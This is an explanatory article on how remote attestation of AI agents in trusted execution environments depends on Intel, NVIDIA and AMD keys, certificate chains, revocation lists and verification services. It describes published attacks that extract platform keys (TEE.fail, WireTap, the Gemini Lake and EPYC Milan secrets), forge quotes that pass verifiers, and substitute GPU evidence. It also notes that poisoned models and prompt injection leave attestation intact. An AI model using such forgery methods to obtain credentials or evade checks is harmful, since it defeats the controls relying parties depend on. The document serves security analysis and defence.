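# How AI agent attestation depends on hardware vendors' keys and services

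## What an agent's attestation proves and whose keys it rests on

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party what software it is running. The hardware takes a cryptographic hash of each piece of software as it loads (a measurement), signs the measurements with a key that the computer's operator should be unable to reach, and sends the result to whoever asked. A bank's server might refuse to deal with a machine that fails this check, and a hospital system might refuse to send it health records. Both examples come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols.

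An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans a task, calls outside tools, keeps a memory and may pass work to other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, points out that a cloud provider who controls the hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) can read an agent's model weights and its user's data unencrypted, whatever protections the agent's own software has. To prevent this, the agent can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that shields code and data from the machine's operator. A TEE that covers a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Attestation lets an outsider check that the agent is running inside a TEE.

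Suppose a company is about to give an agent the password to its payment system. A software firm built the agent and runs it on a server rented from Google Cloud. The server has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, the chip that runs the model. The processor uses Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced that confidential machines with H100 GPUs were generally available to customers.

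In the IETF's vocabulary, the virtual machine and its GPU are the attester, which produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a verdict. The company is the relying party because it acts on the verdict. Intel and NVIDIA are endorsers because they vouch that their chips can produce trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that known-good software should produce. This example has several, including Google for the virtual machine's firmware and the software firm for the agent. The company can get the verdict in two ways. Either the agent obtains it and shows it to the company, as a traveller shows a passport, or the company receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer runs a background check. One firm may hold several roles, and here Intel can be endorser, reference value provider and verifier at once.

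### From measurement to signed evidence

The process starts when the host creates the virtual machine. At that point the TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential machines, measures the new machine's contents, according to *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models. Each layer of software then measures the next before starting it, from firmware to bootloader to operating system kernel.

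According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the firmware's measurement goes into a field named MRTD, and those of the rest of the boot chain go into runtime registers, or RTMRs. Ordinary programs are not recorded unless the machine's user adds them to RTMR[3]. The agent and its model are ordinary programs and files, so the evidence can be fully valid and still identify only the firmware and operating system underneath them. In a sample verdict that Intel (2026) publishes for a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs, the visible digits of RTMR[3] are all zeros. The software firm therefore has to build the agent and the model into the measured boot image, or have measured software hash them into RTMR[3], and then tell the company which values to expect.

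The company also sends a random number (a nonce), which the virtual machine places in a 64-byte field of its report. If the report comes back with that number and a valid signature, the company knows that the machine signed it after the request, so it isn't a replay of an old report. The same field can tie a public key to the report. If the virtual machine generated the key pair and keeps the private key to itself, the company can encrypt the password with the public key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.

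At this stage the report carries only an authentication code that can be verified on the same physical machine. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, an Intel program on the host, called the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from that host and turns it into a "quote" by signing it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.

The GPU produces its own evidence, a signed report on its firmware and driver. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the design. The GPU combines this fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the report. The GPU's confidential mode requires a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, treats the CPU as the anchor for both. The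 hardware encrypts the link between the CPU and GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation chain validates, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for the newer Blackwell generation.

Two valid pieces of evidence may still come from two different machines. *PRA-TLS* (2026) sets out to detect relay attacks, in which an attacker passes the request to another legitimate machine and presents its answer as the target's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) links the two pieces of evidence by placing the NVIDIA report inside the user data field of the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both. In Google Cloud's documented set-up, that link depends more on the GPU driver inside the virtual machine, which opens the encrypted session with the GPU. Google Cloud calls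 the official driver the root of trust for GPU attestation and recommends Secure Boot, a setting that admits only signed drivers.

### Certificate chains and revocation

The company now holds two signed documents but recognises neither signing key. It can check the keys using certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular subject, here a chip. *RFC 5280*, the internet's certificate standard, explains that users start with only a few public keys they are sure of, so they often need a chain of certificates to get from a key they know to one they don't (Cooper, 2008). The company installs Intel's root key once. That root certifies an intermediate authority at Intel, the authority certifies this server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and the PCK authenticates the key that signed the quote. The GPU's chain has five certificates and ends at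 an NVIDIA root. No higher authority certifies either root, and the company accepts them because they belong to Intel and NVIDIA.

Web certificates expire, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. But some devices have no sensible expiry date, as Cooper notes, and the GPU's certificate in Intel's sample verdict is valid until the end of the year 9999. Expiry doesn't protect a chip like that, so if somebody extracts its key, only revocation can withdraw trust.

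An issuer can revoke certificates by publishing a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. Because the issuer signs the list, a verifier can use a copy from anyone without having to trust the source. However, verifiers can count on learning of a revocation only when the next list is due. Intel distributes CRLs along with the other collateral that a verifier needs, such as current TCB versions (the security versions of the firmware and microcode beneath the TEE). Its terms of use require production users to keep a cached copy instead of asking Intel for each check. The copies currently expire 30 days after download, so a verifier that refreshes only when its copy expires could keep accepting a revoked platform for most of a month.

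With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the checker asks a server about one certificate instead of consulting a revocation list. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The signer must be the issuer, a server the issuer has designated, or another server the checker has chosen to trust. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines "good" to mean, at a minimum, that no certificate with that serial number is currently revoked. A "good" answer does not establish that the issuer ever issued such a certificate or that the chip is sound.

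OCSP answers can be more current than a revocation list, but the checker has to trust the server and be able to reach it. Error messages such as "try later" are unsigned, so the checker cannot tell a server fault from network interference. Under the protocol, the checker does not accept the certificate until an answer arrives. Software that accepts it without an answer effectively has no revocation check.

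OCSP also lets the server's owner see who is asking about which certificates. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, closed its OCSP service in August 2025 mainly for that reason and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. GPU attestation still relies on OCSP. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an OCSP service that reports the status of device identity certificates in real time, so whoever runs it can see which chips people are checking and when.

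### The verdict and the release of the password

Intel lists four checks on a quote. The signature must chain to Intel's root, the TCB must be at an acceptable level, the measurements must match the expected ones, and the report data must contain the right nonce or public key. Any party may run these checks and decide what counts as a pass. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to run them with open-source tools. The tools download Intel's collateral and check the revocation lists and the nonce. They then fetch Google's signed reference value for its firmware and compare it with MRTD.

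CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an outside test of this combination of chips on early-access machines at Google Cloud, gives an idea of how much a customer can verify alone. Engineers at the Athens security firm computed one boot register in advance and matched it exactly. They also matched the firmware measurement, using Google's tool. They did not compute another register, RTMR[0], which proved more complex to reproduce. The firmware match shows that the machine runs the firmware Google endorsed, but because its source remained partly opaque, an outsider cannot say fully what the firmware does.

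The company may prefer to pay someone else to verify the evidence. Intel sells a service, Intel Trust Authority, that checks the TDX quote itself and by default forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA compares that evidence with the signed reference values it publishes for its own products, as its *Architecture Overview* outlines, and returns a signed result. Intel includes NVIDIA's result in its own and signs the combined result. If NVIDIA's service does not respond, Intel issues no result.

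Intel's sample verdict shows that the company must still decide whether to trust a machine even when every signature is valid. In the GPU half, the certificates have the status "good" and the overall result is true. The CPU half gives the TCB status as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories, so the machine lacks fixes that Intel has already published. If the company's policy checked only Intel's signature and the overall GPU result, the password would go to a machine with known weaknesses.

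If the verdict satisfies the policy, a key broker releases the password. A key broker is a service that holds secrets and releases them only after successful attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, recommends key brokers for AI agents in *Securing the Agentic Future*.

### What the company accepts without proof

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of another system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about that system. The procedure above gives the company information about trustworthiness, but the company must still decide whether to trust. Forough and colleagues name four assumptions behind any such decision: the hardware's root of trust behaves as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party meant to trust, the standard cryptography is unbroken, and the verifier checks properly. No firm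 controls the cryptography, but the parties behind the other three assumptions can be named.

| What the company accepts | Who controls it | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel certified only genuine processors and has kept its own secrets safe | Intel | Key made at manufacture |
| The processor and the TDX module isolate and measure as designed | Intel | Key made at manufacture |
| The GPU's fused key is secret and its firmware reports truthfully | NVIDIA | Key made at manufacture |
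| Revocation lists and TCB information are complete and current | Intel | Published status |
| OCSP answers and GPU reference values are correct | NVIDIA | Published status |
| The endorsed virtual firmware is harmless | Google | Published status |
| The verification service really ran the checks it reports | Intel, with NVIDIA for the GPU | Someone's verdict |
| The agent's measurements belong to code worth trusting | The software firm and any auditor | Someone's verdict |
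| The key broker applies the company's policy | Whoever runs the broker | Someone's verdict |

Dependence on a key made at manufacture is the hardest to escape. The key is in place before the chip is sold, so a customer who comes to doubt it can do little except choose other hardware. The customer also depends on the chip's design, since a certificate for the key is only as trustworthy as the circuits that decide what the key signs. Birkholz and colleagues describe what can go wrong in the factory. If the maker generates keys outside the chip, it has to copy them in, and at some point each key exists unencrypted, protected by anything from a secure area in silicon to a locked door. If the chip generates its own key and never releases it, the maker must still keep attackers from slipping their own keys into the batch for certification.

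*TEE Anchor* (2026) states that hardware vendors know the attestation key or the secret from which it derives. CENSUS reports that Intel keeps one of each processor's two root keys in a hardware security module and could sign attestation keys itself. For that reason, CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves and not to rely on a service's verdict alone. This helps against a lax verification service but does little against someone who holds a signing key, because a forger can write the expected measurements and the fresh nonce into a false quote.

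Attestation checks depend on published status for as long as the machine is in use. Intel or NVIDIA can change the outcome of a check without anyone touching the server by revoking a certificate, raising the TCB version it considers current or ceasing to publish. A customer can use saved copies during an interruption, but only until they expire. Checks also depend on published reference values, which have another weakness. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM security chip, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. If a state compelled a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, the provider could endorse that build's hash and the check would pass.

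An outside verdict is the easiest of these things to do without, because the company can run its own verifier. It then no longer needs to trust a service that CENSUS counts as an additional trust anchor. It loses some convenience, since an outside verdict lets a relying party have a trust relationship with one signer instead of a larger set, as Birkholz and colleagues observe. The company's own verifier would still check signatures against the makers' roots and fetch the makers' collateral, so the table's rows for keys and published status would not change.

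In the example, the cloud operator and the chip maker are separate firms, which gives some protection because certain attacks would require both to be dishonest and work together. The Trusted Computing Group makes this point and adds that cloud providers increasingly build their own chips, in which case one firm holds both roles.

### What valid evidence leaves open

A quote shows that a genuine Intel processor signed it, but not who has physical possession of that processor. Possession makes a number of attacks possible, and Birkholz and colleagues give this as a reason why a verifier might trust machines on its own premises but refuse identical ones that belong to others. Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk that the technology does not remove. A server in a Google data centre and the same model in an attacker's workshop can therefore produce equally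 valid quotes. To tell them apart, the company also needs a statement of custody, such as Google's public registry of its host machines, which again relies on Google's word.

Attestation also does not cover how the agent behaves. If its developers gave it a bad goal, the TEE will still execute that goal. A model that somebody poisoned during training will attest correctly, since the hash matches the poisoned file. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, changes no measured code. Forough and colleagues say the hardware cannot address any of these problems. The hardware also cannot protect data that has left the machine, so once the agent uses the password at an outside service, protecting it depends on that service's own controls. Availability is not guaranteed either, because the cloud operator can still refuse to run the virtual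 machine, slow it down or delay its attestation.

These limits apply to any confidential machine, but they are more serious for agents, which hold credentials and can act on them. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects agents to hold the keys to digital wallets and sign transactions, so a false attestation could lead directly to stolen money. Intel's sample verdict is valid for five minutes, while an agent may keep a password and work for hours, gathering documents and memories that no launch measurement covers. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and the state of an agent that reads untrusted text all day changes almost constantly.

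Agents may also check one another. The consortium wants every exchange between agents to be cryptographically authenticated, with each agent's identity bound to the measurement of its code. Each agent then becomes a relying party, with no person present to question an "OutOfDate" result. Attestation at each step can establish which code is running there but, according to Forough and colleagues, not that the user's original intention survived as one agent passed the work to the next. An attacker with an extracted signing key could also forge a quote that would pass at any step where the agent accepted that maker's root, until the maker revoked the key and the revocation reached every verifier.

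## Intel: a platform key extracted and revoked

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted a PCK, Intel's per-platform key, from a fully updated server. They used it to sign quotes for software that no TEE was protecting, and standard verifiers accepted the quotes. One key was enough because every quote a server issues depends on its PCK.

### From Intel's root to a quote

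The chain starts with Intel's self-signed root certificate. Intel's certificate specification (2020) puts two intermediate certificate authorities (CAs) beneath it. The Processor CA covers servers with one processor package (the unit that fits into a socket), and the Platform CA covers servers with several. Each authority issues PCK certificates and signs a list of those it has revoked. A PCK certificate applies to one platform at one TCB version, so after a firmware security update the platform has a new PCK and needs a new certificate.

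The PCK stays on the server, where only the Provisioning Certification Enclave may use it. This enclave is a small Intel program that runs under Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older TEE, which protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines. The enclave uses the PCK to certify the attestation key that the quoting enclave creates for signing quotes.

| Link in the chain | Holder of the private key | What the key signs | Certificate lifetime |
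|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Intel | The intermediate authorities and the authority for TCB information | Until the end of 2049 |
| Processor CA or Platform CA | Intel | PCK certificates and revocation lists | About 15 years |
| PCK certificate | Provisioning Certification Enclave on the server | Attestation keys | About 7 years |
| Attestation key | Quoting enclave on the server | Quotes | – |

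TDX relies on SGX's attestation chain. Chuang and colleagues noticed that TDX and SGX quotes depend on the same enclave and the same PCK. A TDX quote for a confidential virtual machine is therefore only as trustworthy as SGX's protection of that enclave, a small program on the host.

### What "UpToDate" means

Verifiers get the rest of their data from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service, which supplies PCK certificates, revocation lists, the expected identity of the quoting enclave and a table of TCB levels for each processor family. In Intel's documented procedure, the verifier reads the processor family and 17 version numbers from the PCK certificate. It then goes down that family's table to the first level whose numbers the platform equals or exceeds, and assigns the platform that level's status.

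"OutOfDate" means that the platform lacks a fix, and "Revoked" means that nobody should trust it. Other values cover platforms that have current versions but may still need a settings change or extra protections in the software inside the TEE. "UpToDate", the best result, means only that the platform has every fix that attestation currently enforces. Intel decides when enforcement begins.

Intel publishes each new table on two schedules. The early version commonly appears on the day a flaw becomes public, and the standard version 12 months later. The service returns the standard version unless the verifier requests the early one. Under this default setting, a server can therefore lack a published fix for most of a year and still count as UpToDate. Intel describes the delay as a grace period and lets relying parties apply their own criteria. The company in the payment example could do so only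 if it knew about the setting.

No status value records whether anyone has copied the server's key.

### What Intel keeps of each chip's secrets

Each processor has two root keys in its fuses. Intel keeps a copy of one, the Provisioning Root Key, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that first appeared in 2021. On a single-package server, Intel derives the PCK from this copy so that it can certify that key, and anyone who obtained the copy could derive the PCK too. The paper mentions no copy of the other root key, the Sealing Root Key, from which the chip derives keys for encrypting stored data.

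In a server with several packages, the packages jointly generate random platform keys when the server is first assembled, often far from any Intel factory. Intel cannot know these keys in advance, so the server sends its platform provisioning keys to Intel's registration service in a manifest. The service checks that every package is genuine and unrevoked, derives the PCK and issues the certificate.

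If the operator registers the platform directly, Intel stores the platform's keys. If the operator instead submits the manifest with a request for a PCK certificate, Intel discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK and keeps only metadata about the platform. A "Cached Keys" flag in the certificate shows the relying party whether Intel stores the keys.

The relying party has to trust Intel that the deletion happened. Even after the deletion, it still depends on Intel, because Intel's certificate authorities could certify any key they chose as a PCK. The main benefit of the deletion is that a thief who broke into Intel's key store would find nothing for that platform.

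### WireTap and TEE.fail

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that researchers from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had disclosed four weeks earlier. WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that extracting a key took 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that the researchers forged SGX quotes that passed Intel's own Quote Verification Library. It says they also used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

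TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5 memory, and therefore to TDX. The attacker needs control of the host's operating system and physical access to the server, to place a device between the processor and its memory. Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tools a hobbyist would own. According to the Ritual engineer, extraction took about 15 minutes.

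The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. They extracted the PCK from an Intel machine with UpToDate status. This gave them more than an attestation key would have, because they could certify attestation keys they had made, without Intel's quoting enclave, and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. One forged TDX quote verified as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

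The cause was deterministic memory encryption. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the traffic can learn from the repetitions without breaking the cipher. *TEE Anchor* traces Battering RAM, another memory attack from 2025, to the same property.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. That design also kept a tree of integrity data, which took up memory and slowed programs down. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the tree so that SGX could scale to large servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel told them that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so servers already in use will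 remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

The AMD result was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software, whereas AMD's chips sign attestation reports with a different key, the VCEK. AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential machine's encrypted memory, but it has no effect on a device attached to the memory itself.

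The AMD result is still serious for agents, because an agent that signs payments from a digital wallet uses its key in much the same way as the software in the experiment did. Somebody with this access could take the wallet key directly, without needing to forge a quote.

### GPU work outside any protection

Without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, the researchers presented the genuine attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, next to a forged TDX quote. They then ran a notebook server and a chat front end for a language model, both without TEE protection, and NVIDIA's check passed.

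In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers explain that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The substitution worked because they had forged that anchor. Placing the NVIDIA report inside the TDX quote stops only an attacker who has to use a real quote. An attacker with a PCK can forge the quote, including its user data, and put any GPU's report there.

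In the payment example, the attacker could put their own public key in the forged quote. The company would then encrypt the password with that key, and the attacker could read it. If the company accepts every genuine Intel platform, the attacker would not need to enter the data centre that houses the real agent. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge the quote.

### The agent and blockchain projects exposed

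Most of the targets were blockchain projects. Many of them let anyone with a trusted attestation join, wherever their machine is, so the person with physical access to it may well be the attacker.

BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. Flashbots, the research company behind BuilderNet, replied that the test used a non-production copy in a laboratory. In production, operators must use approved clouds, and BuilderNet checks their network addresses as well as their attestations. This is a fair answer to the charge that BuilderNet itself was open to attack, but it is also a concession that the attestation was insufficient without somebody to vet the operators.

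The researchers attacked Secret, which had a market value of $57 million, without needing the PCK. They took one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the validators share. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this.

The main link to AI agents is Phala Network, a company that rents out confidential machines. Its dstack software packages ordinary applications for TDX, and the researchers broke the guarantees of every application that relies on it. Phala's Turkish product page *Gizli AI Ajanları* ("confidential AI agents") offers agents built on this foundation. Customers fetch a quote that covers the whole machine and its GPU mode and verify it on their own computers, so they don't have to take Phala's word for it. The page gives Intel's hardware signature as the root of trust. This design removes the need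 to trust the host but makes customers more dependent on the PCK.

The documentation of ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, lists Phala on Intel TDX as its primary TEE provider and says that keys derived inside the TEE cannot leave the enclave. After TEE.fail, that claim holds only if no attacker has physical access to the server.

Automata checks Intel quotes with programs on a blockchain. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers demonstrated their forgery against its verifier on a test network. A blockchain verifier is public and hard to tamper with, but it applies the same rules as any other verifier, so it accepts a false quote with a valid signature.

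### Physical attacks as "out of scope"

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. In it, Intel repeats its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also says these attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations.

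Both firms had made the exclusion before TEE.fail. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues warned in a note to a table that the new encryption could protect confidentiality only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. TEE.fail exploited that limitation. The same table listed the server design as having no protection against physical tampering or replay.

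The sales case for these products is broader. Johnson and colleagues open their paper with cloud firms that want to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". In a 2023 security review, Google described TDX as an assurance that it cannot read customers' private information even if it fully controls the hypervisor and the host's kernel. In a white paper on TDX, Intel claims some defence against physical attacks on memory, including the capture of its contents, but excludes replay. In a technical paper dated six months after TEE.fail, Intel (2026) still defines TDX as protection from the hypervisor, the host operating system and the "cloud administrator".

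The vendors had in mind an administrator who works over the network, not one who can also open the server, and customers cannot tell from a quote which kind they have. Google's statement is the most careful of these because it covers only control through software. Intel's definition does not distinguish between software control and physical access.

The exclusion matters little when a customer knows that the server is in a well-guarded data centre. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites, and considers it reasonable to rely on them for most purposes. But the customer is then trusting the cloud operator, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. When an agent runs on a stranger's hardware, the quote is the only protection offered, and the most likely attack on it is one of those excluded.

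### The revocation of November 2025

The researchers also put a bot online that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded with new revocation lists and, in a notice on its community forum, asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes. All the lists in the notice came from the Platform CA, so the key belonged to a multi-package server.

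The researchers had supplied a sample verification tool with the bot. Intel warned that this tool would keep accepting the forgeries because it used a saved copy of the old list. The tool's cryptography worked correctly, but the old list still carried a valid Intel signature and did not include the bot's certificate.

Other verifiers could have made the same mistake. Intel published the new list 12 days after the disclosure of TEE.fail. Saved copies stay valid for 30 days, so a verifier with a copy from 8 November could have accepted the bot's quotes until about 8 December. Intel also describes set-ups in which many platforms share a single cache, so one stale copy would give all of them the outdated list.

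The bot was an easy case because it advertised its forgeries and its quotes led to the certificate that Intel needed to revoke. Intel would have no evidence of a thief who forged one quote to collect one password, because the signature is mathematically as valid as a real one and the server the key came from keeps working normally. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it to its security team, but someone must first have a reason to suspect it. The revocation list therefore covers only thefts that were discovered, and its length doesn't show how many stolen keys are in circulation.

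Intel can also withdraw trust from a whole group of platforms by raising the TCB version it considers current. Each platform that installs the update gets a new PCK, and verification then rates quotes that rely on the old one OutOfDate. Intel usually responds to software flaws this way. Against TEE.fail, the update would retire keys that attackers already hold, but they could extract the new ones in the same way.

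Intel has been slow to withdraw trusted status even for flaws that an update can fix. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study of SGX in practice, documented platforms that kept a trusted status for months after researchers disclosed a flaw affecting them, such as ÆPIC Leak, a processor bug made public that year. Intel has to give operators time to patch, since an immediate change of status would cut off honest servers along with vulnerable ones. During that time the relying party carries the risk, and a verifier on the default schedule will not warn it.

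### Resetting a platform and buying used processors

An operator who fears that someone has copied a multi-package server's PCK can delete the platform keys and have the packages generate new ones. The server then counts as a new platform, with a new PCK and a new PIID, the identifier of that installation. It must register again, and Intel's service refuses the registration if Intel has revoked any of the server's packages. If registration succeeds, the server can issue quotes that anyone with a copy of the old key cannot forge.

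The reset does not cancel the old certificate, so the thief can keep signing quotes under the old platform identity until Intel revokes the certificate or it expires, about seven years after issue. A relying party that accepts any genuine Intel platform would accept these forged quotes. It would reject them if it also required a signed statement of who holds the machine, tied to the current PIID. The reset also cannot recover a password or wallet key that the thief has already collected, and it does not change the memory encryption, so anyone who regains access could repeat the theft.

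Single-package servers can get a different PCK only by moving to a new TCB version, because their PCK comes from a secret in the processor's fuses that no reset can change.

These limits matter most for used hardware. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, a customer writing as Elod warned that someone could extract the key months or years before a processor reaches its final owner, perhaps before selling it second-hand, and use the key later. Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports, how long they take, and whether an owner could combine them with a physical inspection and then lock the server away. As of November 2025, no one had replied.

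Under Intel's published design, a processor that moves to another multi-package platform must not keep using the old platform's keys. A buyer who assembles the server, generates and registers fresh keys, and keeps strangers away from it afterward should therefore have a PCK that the seller never saw. This protects the buyer's own quotes but doesn't protect anyone else, because the seller may still hold the old platform's PCK with a valid certificate and can use it without the processor.

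### The Gemini Lake wrapping key

A PCK can be replaced on some servers, but secrets in the silicon cannot. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Mark Ermolov reported extracting one of these secrets, the SGX Global Wrapping Key, from Intel's Gemini Lake processors, a family of low-power chips introduced in 2017 for inexpensive laptops and small desktop computers. He reached the key by running his own microcode on the chip.

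A wrapping key encrypts other keys. This one protects the individual secrets in each chip's fuses, and chips of the same design share it. Someone who has the key and can read a Gemini Lake chip's encrypted fuses could recover that chip's root keys and use them to forge its attestations. No update can replace the wrapping key, so SGX attestations from this chip family should no longer be trusted.

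The extraction does not expose Intel's certificate-signing keys or the contents of the fuses in Xeon servers, which have a different design. Gemini Lake never supported TDX, and a forged TDX quote under a Gemini Lake certificate should also fail the status check, because the certificate names the processor family and the verifier would look for a TDX table for that family. Forged SGX quotes do not face this obstacle. A relying party that still accepts SGX quotes from any Intel processor can protect itself by refusing the Gemini Lake family codes, without waiting for Intel to revoke the chips individually.

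## AMD: versioned chip keys and the seed extracted from EPYC Milan

AMD protects confidential virtual machines with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Every EPYC server chip that supports it contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which sets up the protection, measures each new virtual machine and signs its attestation report. The chip derives the signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from a secret seed in its fuses. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted this seed, using only software, from a chip of the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released, so a firmware update cannot stop them.

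### AMD's root keys and certificate service

An AMD root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). Milan and the later Genoa and Turin generations each have their own root and intermediate keys. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, and a VCEK certificate is valid for seven.

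Verifiers obtain all of these from AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS). According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, anyone who knows a chip's hardware ID and product line can request its certificate. The request also gives the chip's firmware versions, and the service then creates the matching certificate without keeping a copy. The specification allows customers to request certificates for future versions, so that they have them ready before an update, but it also lists any request above the latest version as an error.

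To write such a certificate, AMD has to know the public key that the chip will have at a given version. A Milan chip has four version numbers, three with 128 possible values and one with 256, for a total of more than 500 million combinations. AMD could hardly have recorded a public key for each combination in the factory, so it presumably keeps every chip's seed, or a secret from which it can derive the keys. The relying party has to trust AMD to guard it.

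A verifier can check reports offline, without contacting AMD's service, if it has stored copies of the VCEK certificate, the certificates above it and the revocation list for the product line. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, from the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, explains how to store them.

Cloud providers can sign reports with a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the VLEK comes from a seed specific to one provider and one product line, so all the provider's servers of that line can share it. AMD maintains the seed, according to *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from another vendor, enclaive. The certificate contains the provider's name where a VCEK certificate would have the chip's ID, so a relying party can identify the provider whose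 machine signed the report but not the individual machine.

The VLEK's security depends on the chip's own secret because, according to Shen and Qin, the provider delivers the VLEK to each chip through a channel that the VCEK protects. A seed stolen from one server might therefore expose a key that the provider's other servers also use, although Shen and Qin do not report trying this.

### How the firmware version enters the key

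An operator who controls a server can reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, break into the secure processor and take the keys it holds. AMD designed the VCEK so that this attacker could not obtain the key for a newer firmware version. The design relies on a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Suppose firmware versions run only from 0 to 5. Version 5 uses the root seed itself, and each lower version uses a hash of the next higher version's value.

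| Firmware version | Value from which the key comes | Can a chip at version 3 compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Root seed | No |
| 4 | Root seed hashed once | No |
| 3 | Root seed hashed twice | Yes |
| 2 | Root seed hashed three times | Yes |
| 1 | Root seed hashed four times | Yes |
| 0 | Root seed hashed five times | Yes |

When the chip starts, permanent code in the secure processor reads the root seed and hashes it as many times as the installed version requires. It passes the result to the firmware and blocks access to the seed until the next restart. Firmware at version 3, for example, receives the root seed hashed twice. It can hash that value again to produce the keys for versions 2, 1 and 0. Enclaive notes that this lets customers carry secrets from an old version to the current one. The firmware would have to reverse a hash to produce the key for version 4.

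If AMD then finds a flaw in version 3 and fixes it in version 4, an attacker can still go back to version 3, exploit the flaw and steal that version's key. With that key, they can forge reports that claim version 3 or lower, but a relying party that requires version 4 will reject them. An attacker with the root seed, however, can hash it any number of times and so forge a report for any version in the table.

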